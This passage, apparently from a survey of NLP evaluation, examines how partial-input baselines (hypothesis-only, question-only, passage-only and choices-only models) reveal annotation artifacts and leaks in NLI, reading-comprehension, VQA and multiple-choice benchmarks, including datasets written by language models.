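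The rest depends on who or what the sentence is about. The BiLSTM correctly classified "Experts" as sentient and "The campaign" as not sentient, but it failed on vague phrases like "Each side". Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias from SNLI's, because campaigns aren't sentient and a model should learn that. Even so, SPR is a poor test of whether a model uses the premise.

FN+ probably has a large leak despite its small gain in the table. Poliak and colleagues suspected that the BiLSTM was detecting bad grammar, so they checked 200 hypotheses by hand, 50 for each combination of true label and predicted label. Among the entailed hypotheses, 88 percent of those the model labelled correctly were grammatical, compared with 68 percent of those it labelled incorrectly. Among the hypotheses that weren't entailed, the figures were 20 and 38 percent.

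If we weight these figures by how often each combination occurs in the development set, about 77 percent of entailed hypotheses are grammatical, compared with about 24 percent of the others. A person who judged only grammar would therefore get roughly 76 percent of the labels right. The BiLSTM got 62.4 percent on the development set, and the best full-input model got 80.5 percent on the test set. The 76 percent figure is a rough estimate because each group had only fifty sentences, but it suggests that the BiLSTM missed most of the information about the labels in the hypotheses.

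The result on DPR (Definite Pronoun Resolution) is even less reassuring. Its premises are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and its hypotheses replace the pronoun with one of the candidates, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The hypothesis repeats nearly everything in the premise, so anyone who knows about dogs can label it without the premise. Poliak and colleagues note that this should favour a hypothesis-only model as much as possible. Their hypothesis-only model still did no better than chance, and neither did the best full-input model of the time. The result reflects the limits of those models, and a model with more common sense would probably do well from the hypotheses alone.

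### Construction method or size

Poliak and colleagues report no general trend by construction method, so the leaks can't be attributed simply to asking people to write hypotheses. Both elicited datasets leak a lot, and three of the five judged datasets showed no leak. The elicited datasets also have the largest gains relative to the majority baseline, but SPR, a recast dataset, has the largest share of possible gain.

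The results track dataset size more closely than construction method. The four datasets with no gain are the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer, and the six with a gain all have about 25,000 or more. A BiLSTM that starts with little more than word vectors may need more than a few thousand examples to learn a subtle cue, and until it learns one, it does best by predicting the majority label. Some datasets may therefore show no gain because they have too little training data.

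Word frequencies give some separate evidence that MPE (Multiple Premise Entailment) is cleaner than SNLI. MPE's premises are four captions of one photo, and its hypotheses are simplified from either a fifth caption of that photo or a caption of another. Poliak and colleagues listed the frequent words most strongly associated with each label. Every word on SNLI's list appears with its label at least 81 percent of the time, while most words on MPE's list do so 50 to 67 percent of the time. MPE's weaker associations make sense if nobody wrote its hypotheses to be true or false of a given premise. But the comparison only rules out obvious single-word cues, and the counts are small.

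To separate the two explanations, one could train the BiLSTM on random subsets of SNLI with 3,000, 10,000 and 25,000 pairs. If it still beat the majority baseline by a wide margin with 3,000 pairs, dataset size would not explain the zeros. The elicited group also can't show what happens when people write hypotheses under different instructions, because MultiNLI closely follows SNLI's procedure.

### Hypotheses from language models

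Dataset builders now often ask a language model to write examples because it is cheaper and faster than hiring people. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this gets rid of the artifacts. They gave SNLI's worker instructions, including the example with the dogs, to four models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2. Each model wrote three hypotheses per premise for a third of SNLI's training premises and for the premises of an evaluation set. This gave 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model.

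They then read 300 pairs from each set to check the labels. They agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels, 89.7 percent of Llama-2's and 83.7 percent of Mistral's, compared with 92.7 percent of SNLI's. They agreed with 77.0 percent of PaLM 2's labels and dropped that set. Most of the errors were in hypotheses that were supposed to be entailed.

For each remaining model, and for a matching part of SNLI, they trained a hypothesis-only BERT and tested it on all four evaluation sets:

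| Trained on hypotheses from | SNLI (%) | Llama-2 (%) | Mistral (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The diagonal shows BERT's accuracy on new hypotheses from the same source, which was 72 percent on SNLI and between 86 and 96 percent on the model-written sets. Replacing the workers with models therefore made the problem much worse. On all three model-written sets, BERT without the premise agreed with the labels at least as often as Proebsting and Poliak did after reading both sentences. The labels in these sets record what the model was asked to write, and BERT can infer this from the wording of the hypothesis even when the model that wrote it got the logic wrong.

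The models often reused the same phrases. More than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions contain "swimming in a pool", which is over a fifth of the contradictions it wrote for the training set. People swimming in a pool can't be doing most of the things that captions describe, so the phrase works the same way as the workers' "sleeping", but it was used far more often. Mistral wrote "sitting on a bench" over 10,000 times. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a naive Bayes classifier that could only look for ten words scored above 60 percent on each of the model-written sets, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

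The rest of the table shows how well the cues carry over from one source to another. Surprisingly, BERT trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88 percent) than on SNLI's own (72 percent). BERT trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored only 65 percent on SNLI. This is probably because GPT-4 relied on only a few of the workers' methods. SNLI has enough generic entailments and purpose clauses for a classifier to learn the methods GPT-4 used most, but GPT-4's hypotheses contain few examples of the workers' other methods.

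Some of the overlap may come from the instructions in the prompt, which include several of the words that predict the label, such as "There" for entailment and "couch" for contradiction. Language models tend to copy wording from their prompts. The models may also have seen SNLI in training. They didn't reproduce its hypotheses word for word, and a manual review found no paraphrases, but they could still have picked up its style.

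*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* acknowledges that these results all come from a single prompt. The models also generated each set of hypotheses without access to earlier sets, so they couldn't follow the advice SNLI's workers got against reusing sentences. The accuracies are for unfiltered output from models that are now three years old. A dataset builder who varied the prompt and removed repetitive hypotheses might get a much better result, even with the same models.

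### Recent audits

New examples in the style of an old dataset can still carry its cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) took a classifier trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses and tested it on new items with premises from Wikipedia. The classifier scored 54.3 percent on MultiNLI and 65.5 percent on new items in MultiNLI's style, where 39 percent of contradictions contained a negation word. As with SNLI and GPT-4, the imitation was easier for the classifier than the original. On a second set of new items, designed to be free of cues and with no negation words in its contradictions, the score fell to 41.9 percent. The drop mainly shows that this set lacks most of MultiNLI's cues, and a classifier trained on the new hypotheses might find others.

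Audits that use much simpler classifiers can underestimate the problem. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) used a logistic classifier with six surface features, such as length, and reported an AUC of 0.641 for MultiNLI and 0.591 for SNLI, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the labels. SNLI looks cleaner by this measure, but every hypothesis-only classifier above did better on SNLI than on MultiNLI. Most of SNLI's cues are particular words, which a handful of surface features will miss.

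*SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests two instruction-tuned language models with and without the premise. Their F1 scores were 77 to 88 percent with both sentences and 21 to 29 percent with only the hypothesis. Since random guessing would score 33 percent, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

The F1 scores don't support that conclusion. F1 combines how many examples of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label, and researchers usually average it over the labels. With three equally common labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would be right a third of the time, but its average F1 would be only 17 percent. A score between 17 and 33 percent therefore suggests that the models gave one answer most of the time, which is reasonable for a prompted model that has no premise.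 Finding out whether the hypotheses contain cues would require training a classifier on them and comparing its accuracy with the majority baseline.

Fact-checking datasets are structured like NLI datasets, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) trained claim-only models on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims in which people wrote the false claims by negating true ones. These models scored well above the majority baseline, while models trained on automatically generated claims scored close to random. The study takes this as a sign that the generated claims lack the bias found in SciFact.

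But it tested all of these models on SciFact's own claims. The generated claims could have strong cues that don't occur in SciFact, and the study notes that the two kinds of claim may differ. Such a test can be misleading. In the table of transfer scores above, BERT trained on Mistral's hypotheses scored 51 percent on SNLI and 86 percent on other hypotheses from Mistral. A claim-only baseline for generated claims has to be tested on generated claims too.

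The evidence can also reveal the label. Fact-checking datasets usually have a third label, "not enough information", whose examples need evidence that doesn't settle the claim. Some dataset builders use an empty field or an unrelated passage. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, built several versions of SciFact that differ only in this evidence. When they trained DeBERTa, a pretrained encoder, on a version with a fixed placeholder, it identified the placeholder examples perfectly. On versions with relevant but inconclusive evidence, it never predicted "not enough information". The same happened with two other encoders and in all five training runs.

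Training on the placeholder version also hurt a more capable language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Without any training on SciFact, the model recognized 96 percent of 54 inconclusive examples that people had checked, partly because it answered "inconclusive" too often. After training on the placeholder version, it recognized 1 percent. After training on a mixture of all the kinds of evidence, it recognized 86 percent and made fewer mistakes on the other labels.

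A claim-only baseline would not have revealed this problem, because the claims and labels are the same in every version and its score would be too. An evidence-only baseline would detect the placeholder, but it would probably miss an unrelated passage, which looks unusual only next to the claim.

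## What question-only and passage-only models found in reading data

A reading-comprehension example has a passage, a question and often a list of answer options, so researchers can test more partial inputs than with an NLI example. A question-only baseline tests whether a model can guess the answer from the question's wording or from general knowledge. A passage-only baseline tests whether one answer stands out whatever the question is, such as the main character of a story. A choices-only baseline tests whether a model can pick the right option from how people wrote the options. Researchers can also keep only the last sentence of the passage, or the first word of the question, to see how much of each a model needs.

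### Five reading datasets

Kaushik and Lipton found that papers on reading datasets often didn't report how well a model could do without the question or without the passage, so they ran both tests on five datasets. Two were SQuAD and bAbI. The other three use cloze questions, which are sentences with a word or name missing. In the Children's Book Test (CBT), the passage is twenty consecutive sentences from a children's book, and the question is the next sentence with one word removed. In CNN, the passage is a news article, and the question is one of the article's highlights with a name removed. Who-did-What takes its question from one news article and its passage from another about the same events.

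They used three neural networks. The key-value memory network looks up the parts of the passage that best match the question, and the gated-attention reader goes over the passage several times. The third, QANet, was then at the top of the SQuAD leaderboard. The table gives accuracy for every dataset except SQuAD, which is scored by F1, a measure that gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. The guessing rates are estimates based on the average number of options.

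| Dataset | Network | Guessing (%) | Full input (%) | Question-only (%) | Passage-only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, named entities | Memory network | 10 | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| CBT, named entities | Gated-attention reader | 10 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| CBT, common nouns | Memory network | 10 | 37.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| CBT, common nouns | Gated-attention reader | 10 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CBT, verbs | Memory network | 10 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
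| CBT, prepositions | Memory network | 10 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CNN | Gated-attention reader | 4 | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | Gated-attention reader | 29 | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD (F1) | QANet | near 0 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

Kaushik and Lipton report that the passage-only memory network got more than 50 percent right on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. Their results show 13 tasks above 50 percent and one at exactly 50. Neither count means much, because several tasks have yes/no questions, which random guessing would get right about half the time.

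Tasks where a partial-input model matches a good full-input model are better evidence of a leak. A model given only the passage scored 94 percent on task 13 and 100 percent on task 20, the same as with the question. Task 13 is about pairs of people moving between rooms, so the last room in the passage is probably often the answer. The question alone was almost enough on task 18, which asks whether one object fits inside another, presumably because the same few objects keep roughly the same sizes across passages.

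### When less input gives a better score

When the missing word in a Children's Book Test (CBT) question was a verb or preposition, the memory network did slightly better without the passage than with it. The question alone can be informative because it is a whole sentence with one word missing. Most people could fill the gap in "She sat ___ the chair" without reading the previous page. This doesn't explain why adding the passage lowered the score.

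A full-input model could always ignore the passage and do as well as the question-only model. If it does worse by more than chance would explain, it has not learned to use its input well. A partial-input score above the full-input score is therefore evidence of a weak full-input model as well as a leak in the dataset. The clearest case is bAbI's task 3, where the memory network got 39 percent right when given the passage and the question, and 60 percent when given only the passage.

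A weak full-input model can also make the missing part look less important than it is. On CBT's named entities, the memory network lost only 6 points without the passage, but the gated-attention reader lost 24. Someone who had run only the memory network could have concluded that the passage hardly mattered. The question alone still reveals a lot about the answer, since the question-only reader beat 16 of the 19 results originally reported for CBT's named entities.

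Kaushik and Lipton also tested how much of the passage CBT requires by giving another version of the memory network only the last of the twenty sentences. It did about as well as with all twenty on named entities (22.8 against 22.6 percent) and better on prepositions (37.9 against 34.1), but worse on common nouns (24.8 against 31.6) and verbs (45.0 against 48.8). They conclude that the last sentence is enough for some models to perform comparably. This is weak evidence about the task, because a network that gets 22.6 percent where another gets 74.9 barely uses the passage even when it has all of it. The gated-attention reader would have been a better choice for this test.

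### Anonymous names and free choice of answer

Scores on CNN fell sharply without the question or the passage. CNN's creators replaced each name with an arbitrary marker and shuffled the markers from article to article, so a model can't learn that a certain politician is often the answer. Kaushik and Lipton think this could explain the drop. Who-did-What keeps the real names, and there the passage-only model came within 15 points of the full-input model. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that this model had memorized attributes of particular people.

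The raw passage-only scores on CNN and Who-did-What aren't directly comparable, because a CNN article has 26 names on average while a Who-did-What question has only 3.5 options. The passage-only model's gain over guessing was about 60 percent of the full-input model's on Who-did-What and just under half on CNN, a smaller difference than the raw scores suggest. Anonymization doesn't hide which name comes first or occurs most often, so a passage-only model can still use those cues. One could measure the effect of anonymization itself by replacing the names in Who-did-What with markers and retraining the same network.

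SQuAD's low scores have more to do with its answer format. A model answers by marking a span of the passage, and a 150-word paragraph contains more than 11,000 spans, so the model has no short list of options from which to eliminate the implausible ones.

The passage-only score is also low because several questions share each paragraph. If a paragraph has five questions with different answers, a model that can't see the question can get at most one in five right. The passage-only QANet found the exact answer 10.9 percent of the time, about half that limit, so it had learned quite a lot about which parts of a paragraph people ask about. The question-only score was measured on the artificial passages described earlier, and much of the drop may be due to them.

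A model that must choose from all the spans in a paragraph may still not need the whole question. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested models on twelve datasets using only the first one, two or four words of each question. For a SQuAD question about when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system, "When" is enough because the passage contains only one date. Across SQuAD, F1 fell from 77.2 with full questions to 44.6 with four words and 14.9 with one. The scores on shortened questions may be too low, because the paper doesn't describe retraining the models on them.

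### Questions that should need two passages

Multi-hop questions are supposed to require facts from more than one place. WikiHop, for example, asks for a missing fact about a person or thing and supplies several Wikipedia documents and a list of options. Its questions look like database entries, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". Sugawara and colleagues found that F1 fell only from 49.3 to 47.5 when the model was given just the first item of each question, here "country_of_citizenship". The model apparently made little use of the person's name when choosing a country.

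In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a model on WikiHop's questions and answer options without any documents. It got 59.7 percent right, while three published systems that read the documents got between 56.0 and 64.8 percent. In one example, the question asks for somebody's employer, and only one option is an organization that could employ anyone.

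Chen and Durrett then tested HotpotQA, whose questions people wrote to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. HotpotQA normally asks for a span, but they turned it into a multiple-choice test, with nine random names from the documents as wrong options. A model without the documents scored 68.0 percent, and two models with them scored only 68.8 and 70.0. Random names are easy to rule out by type, so carefully chosen options might have given a lower score. A model trained on spans and given the options only afterward reached 76.0 percent, so training on the options seems to have kept the two earlier models with documents from learning to use them.

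Chen and Durrett gave models the whole input but had them score each sentence separately to find the one containing the answer. Their best model succeeded on 66.1 percent of WikiHop questions and 57.2 percent of HotpotQA questions, compared with about 6 percent for a random sentence. For instance, one question is about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A model can skip the intended step of identifying the company because the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" shares so many words with the question. Finding the sentence is easier than finding the answer, so the figures somewhat overstate how many questions need only one sentence.

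*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested a BERT model that answered HotpotQA questions from each of the ten supplied paragraphs separately and kept the answer from the most promising paragraph. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best system on the leaderboard scored 69.8. Some of the systems it nearly matched didn't use BERT, so a better language encoder may explain part of its score.

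Min and colleagues tested people on 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared name. Each question came with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. People scored 82.1 F1 without one of the two linked paragraphs, compared with 87.4 for people who saw all ten. The team then examined 100 questions of this type and judged that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs offered no other plausible answer. In one case, only one of the ten paragraphs was about an actress with a government post. Another 26 questions contained more clues than a reader needed.

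Better irrelevant paragraphs should fix the 35% of questions that can be answered from one paragraph only because the others are easy to rule out, but such paragraphs are hard to find. When Min and colleagues used irrelevant paragraphs chosen to fool their model, its F1 score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it with paragraphs chosen in the same way, its score rose to 60.1.

### Choosing an ending without the story

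The Story Cloze Test gives a model the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings, and the model must choose the right one. *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), which introduced the test, claims that any model doing well on it shows "some level of deeper story understanding". Crowd workers read the four sentences and wrote one right and one wrong ending. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wants her to like him. The right ending has her giving him a second chance, and the wrong one reads "John was happy about being rejected."

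The designers had the same person write both endings so that differences between writers couldn't reveal the answer, and they required each ending to be sensible on its own. They also tried nine simple baselines, which all scored near chance.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a logistic regression model that chose the right story ending 72.4 percent of the time without the story. The model used the length of each ending, short sequences of words and parts of speech, and four-character strings. Another team's endings-only model reached 72.5 percent. Both scores were slightly below the best published result, 74.7 percent.

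The official training stories have no wrong endings, which may be why the designers' baselines missed the leak. Schwartz and colleagues trained their classifier on the development set, which has both right and wrong endings. They found that wrong endings were slightly shorter on average (8.47 words against 8.75), had fewer pronouns and used more negative words, such as "hates". They interpret these as differences in style caused by the writing task. But a word like "hates" is arguably a matter of content, and the classifier may partly have learned that happy endings are more often right.

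They did set a new record of 75.2 percent by adding a language model that reads the story. It scores each ending by

p(ending | story) / p(ending)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to the words. The numerator alone picked the right ending only 55 percent of the time, since it favours any ending made of common words. Dividing by the probability of the ending without the story corrects for this, and the ratio picked the right ending 67.7 percent of the time. The correction uses the same idea as a partial-input baseline: it discounts what the ending contributes on its own.

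### Questions about images

In visual question answering, the image takes the place of the passage. The best-known dataset, VQA, has three questions for each of about 200,000 photos. *VQA* (2015), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that a model given only the question got 50.4 percent right, while a model given both the question and the photo got 57.8 percent. Always answering "yes" would score 29.7 percent.

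Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that the people who wrote the questions could see the photos, which made some answers easy to guess from the question. For example, people asked whether there was a clock tower in the picture when there was one. Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a", without reading any further, scores 87 percent. Other answers can be guessed because they are common. "Tennis" is right for 41 percent of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" for 39 percent of those that start with "How many". When Goyal and colleagues added similar photos with different answers to the same questions, the question-only score fell from 48.2 to 43.0 percent.

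Anyone could guess the answers to some questions, such as the colour of a fire hydrant. To find out how many questions people could answer from common sense, the VQA team asked them to answer without the photo. People got 40.8 percent right, almost ten points below the question-only model. On yes/no questions they got 67.6 percent, less than the 70.8 percent from always answering "yes".

*Ask Your Neurons* (2015) found a gap of about the same size on DAQUAR, an earlier dataset of questions about images. Its model got 17.2 percent right from the questions alone and 19.4 percent with the images, while people without the images got 7.9 percent. The paper suggests that many of the model's answers resemble common sense, but common sense alone wouldn't explain why the model did better than people. The model had the advantage of training on thousands of the dataset's answers. Some of what it learned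 from them may be harmless, such as which of several synonyms the annotators preferred.

### Answers a model already knows

Large language models can also answer a question without the passage if they learned the answer in pretraining. Unlike a leak, which is a pattern in the dataset that a model can learn from other examples, this ability depends on the model's prior knowledge. The networks that Kaushik and Lipton trained on SQuAD had very little world knowledge, but a current language model could probably answer many of the same questions without the passage, since they are about Wikipedia articles.

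A model can score above chance without the passage by using prior knowledge or cues in the wording, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) prompted language models to judge claims from three fact-checking datasets without the evidence. All the models did better than chance, which the paper attributes to prior knowledge. That is plausible, but false claims may also sound less natural than true ones, and a model could use this difference without knowing the facts or being trained on the dataset.

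The same ambiguity arises in *PRELUDE*, a benchmark about long books. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) had language models invent backstories for characters from 13 novels, and asked people who knew the novels well to mark which backstories contradicted the book. The best model without the book, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 F1. Guessing would score about 50, and people scored 81.7 on a sample. Gemini's score fell to 60.7 when it also got forty excerpts from the book. Two of the other seven models also did worse with excerpts, which suggests that the models used them badly or that the excerpts left out what mattered. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got better at recognizing contradictions but much worse at recognizing consistent backstories, so the excerpts seem to have made it label too many backstories as contradictions.

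Gemini can't have memorized the backstories, because they were new, but its training data may have covered the novels. It could also have identified some contradictory backstories because they are outlandish, like the one in which a general learns magic from a hermit so that his army can march faster. Yu and colleagues report that training on the benchmark's examples didn't improve performance. This is some evidence against a strong cue in the wording, though a model could easily fail to learn a subtle one from fewer than 800 examples.

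Comparing scores before and after training on the partial input is a more direct way to separate leaks from knowledge, as with Brown and colleagues' language model on VSI-Bench. Another way is to use passages that no model can have seen. *OKBench* (2025) generates its questions from recent news. Without the article, larger models scored only slightly better than smaller ones, a narrower gap than on a test of general knowledge. With the article, even models with 4 to 7 billion parameters could answer correctly. Both results would be expected if the questions depend on reading rather than memory.

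*CL-bench* (2026) had experts write material that is new or very obscure. Without this material, GPT-5.1, the best model on the benchmark, solved only 0.9 percent of 1,000 tasks.

*A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on its benchmark without the context. Both failed, and the paper concludes that the benchmark isn't contaminated by memorized knowledge. Larger models may know more, though, and as with *SEA-NLI*, prompting alone doesn't rule out leaks.

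Using new material also works only for a time. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, NoCha, that used recently published novels so that models' training data wouldn't cover them. Language models have since largely solved its public part, and they expect the growing training data of newer models to cover any such books. A benchmark that relies on unfamiliar text therefore needs to be retested without the passage on each new generation of models.

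## Answering multiple-choice tests without the question

Many benchmarks for large language models are multiple-choice tests, partly because they are easy to grade automatically. To run a choices-only baseline, researchers can put only the options in a prompt and ask a large language model which one is right, so they don't need a purpose-built classifier like those for the Story Cloze Test.

A prompted model hasn't trained on the dataset, so it can miss cues specific to that dataset, but it can sometimes guess the question from the options. A language model fine-tuned on the options may also learn those cues.

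### Prompting with the options

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, prompted four open models with only the answer options from three benchmarks. ARC has grade-school science questions, MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag asks how a described scene continues. The models beat the majority baseline significantly in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, which it answered with 58.5 percent accuracy.

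Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, so the models could have picked up an obvious pattern in each dataset. The team also considered other explanations, starting with memorization. They gave the models each question with the right answer printed as all four options, or with the options left blank. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and none did much better than the majority baseline. A model could still have remembered the text of the answer, which would help it when it sees the real options.

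They also tested whether the models judged each option on its own or compared the options. They showed a model one option at a time and asked whether the option was true. If the model accepted two options and one was right, it scored one half, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options probably helped. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested did better with one option at a time, perhaps because some endings sound wrong by themselves.

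### Fine-tuning on the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's training split if there was one. Otherwise they split the test set randomly in half, trained on one half and tested on the other.

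The table shows their results and the share of the possible gain over chance. It includes HellaSwag and MMLU along with their revised versions, GoldenSwag and MMLU-Pro. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions, and MMMU-Pro has questions about images.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Choices-only (%) | Share of possible gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
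| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

On MMMU-Pro, the model got 51 percent right with neither the image nor the question. Chandak and colleagues describe their accuracies as lower bounds on the fraction of items that can be solved without the question. A better classifier might find more cues, but the accuracies also include lucky guesses, which the last column allows for. None of these figures measure how a model behaves when it has the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) found no sign that 12 models relied on choices-only shortcuts when they had the question.

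Some cues are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro question about what bacterial cells lack, the right option lists six cell components and is much longer than the other nine. In another, about a change in entropy, the right answer is "0" and every other option has a unit after the number. A prompted model might detect either cue, but it has no information about whether the odd option tends to be right in this benchmark. Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options alone, compared with 41 percent after fine-tuning.

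Testing models only by prompting them can be misleading, as GoldenSwag shows. Models could score up to 70 percent on HellaSwag without the question, so GoldenSwag was selected as a cleaner subset. Prompted models scored lower on GoldenSwag without the question, but after fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored higher on it than on HellaSwag.

Results also depend on the classifier. DeBERTa, a much smaller and older encoder, did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, HellaSwag and MMLU. On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which have ten options, it failed to fit even the training data and scored no better than chance. Training accuracy near chance suggests that the classifier hasn't learned the task, in which case its test score can't be used to judge the dataset.

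Chandak and colleagues split some test sets at random, and their paper doesn't mention keeping related exam questions in the same half. Some of the resulting scores may therefore be higher than they would be on new questions.

### Options written by language models

Chandak and colleagues think the growing use of language models to write answer options makes the problem worse. MMLU-Pro's creators used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten. Choices-only accuracy rose slightly, from 39 to 41 percent, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder. SuperGPQA's creators also used language models. YourBench, a tool that generates whole tests from documents, produced an imitation of MMLU on which the fine-tuned model scored 61 percent.

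When a person writes the right answer and a model writes the wrong ones, as in HellaSwag, a classifier can learn to tell the two styles apart. But a model wrote all the options in the YourBench test, so a difference between authors can't be the only reason a test can be answered without the question. A model may write right and wrong answers differently, as crowd workers did for the Story Cloze Test.

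Wrong options written by a model may also be easier to dismiss. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice questions, and flagged implausible wrong options in 17 percent of MMLU-Pro questions and 7 percent of MMLU questions.

These comparisons support Chandak and colleagues' view, but the benchmarks differ in more than who wrote the options. A cleaner experiment would use two versions of the same questions, one with wrong options written by people and one with wrong options written by a model, and fine-tune a classifier on each.

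### Whether reasoning helps

Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which could make them better at guessing the answer from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without reasoning, both from the full input and from only the options. The prompts contained no solved examples.

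Reasoning raised full-input accuracy in 27 of the 36 pairs of model and benchmark, according to the paper's introduction (its results section gives 25). It raised choices-only accuracy in 15 pairs, and by smaller amounts. On ARC, GPT-5 Mini's choices-only accuracy rose from 46 to 53 percent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 43 to 44. GPT-5 had the highest choices-only accuracy on ARC, at 56 percent.

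Having GPT-5 Mini reason for longer hardly improved its choices-only accuracy. The paper suggests that the models use similar strategies however long they reason. But longer reasoning didn't significantly improve full-input accuracy either, so this result may have little to do with the missing question.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model to answer directly and another by rewarding it for reasoning that led to the right answer. The reasoning version did better with the full input but had little or no advantage when both versions saw only the options.

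The prompt's wording can also affect the score. The study used a prompt that instructed models to use any strategy necessary. With a more standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices-only accuracy on ARC with reasoning fell from 54 to 49 percent, mainly, it seems, because models declined to answer more often. A refusal doesn't show whether the options contain cues, so researchers should ask for a best guess in choices-only prompts and report how often the model refuses.

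A large prompted model can beat a small fine-tuned one when general knowledge is useful. On MMLU, GPT-5 Mini got 49 percent right from the options alone, ten points more than the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. On SuperGPQA, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B got 34 percent right, while *BenchMarker* counted 27 percent of questions as solved from the options, based on a majority vote of three large models. Neither method is reliably the stronger test, so it makes sense to run both.

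### Guessing the missing question

Chandak and colleagues treat any choices-only accuracy above chance as a flaw in the test. *Test-Time Reasoners* argues that this is too simple, because a model can reach the right option using knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Its evidence comes from reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers.

The team read 180 choices-only traces for ARC questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model. Some relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected options that were false regardless of the question, noticed what some of the options had in common or guessed the question. Traces with shallow cues had about half the odds of reaching the right answer on ARC, but no strategy made a significant difference on MMLU. The ARC result may be weaker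 than it looks, because the reported standard errors are too small for a regression on 180 traces.

When a trace included a guess at the question, the team checked whether the guess had the same meaning as the real question. On ARC, it did in 83 percent of cases where the model chose the right option and in 9 percent of cases where it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. None of the guesses repeated the original word for word, although the models could still have seen the questions in training.

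The match rate was lower in *Artifacts or Abduction*, which used older models. LLaMA-2 wrote a question to fit the options from ARC, then answered it. In the 43 cases where its answer was right and its question was answerable, the question matched the original 42 percent of the time. The four models did better with their own questions than with random ones in 11 of 12 combinations, so the guessed questions contained some useful information. On ARC and MMLU, however, this two-step method was about as accurate as asking for the answer directly.

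Even when a model guesses the question correctly, it may have picked its option because of a shallow cue and then written a question to suit it. If that option is right, the question will often match the original because both have the same answer. This alone could make matches much more common when the model chooses correctly than when it chooses wrongly. As a control, one could tell a model which option is right, ask it to guess the question and count the matches. If the rate were again around 80 percent, the matches would be weak evidence of how the model had chosen.

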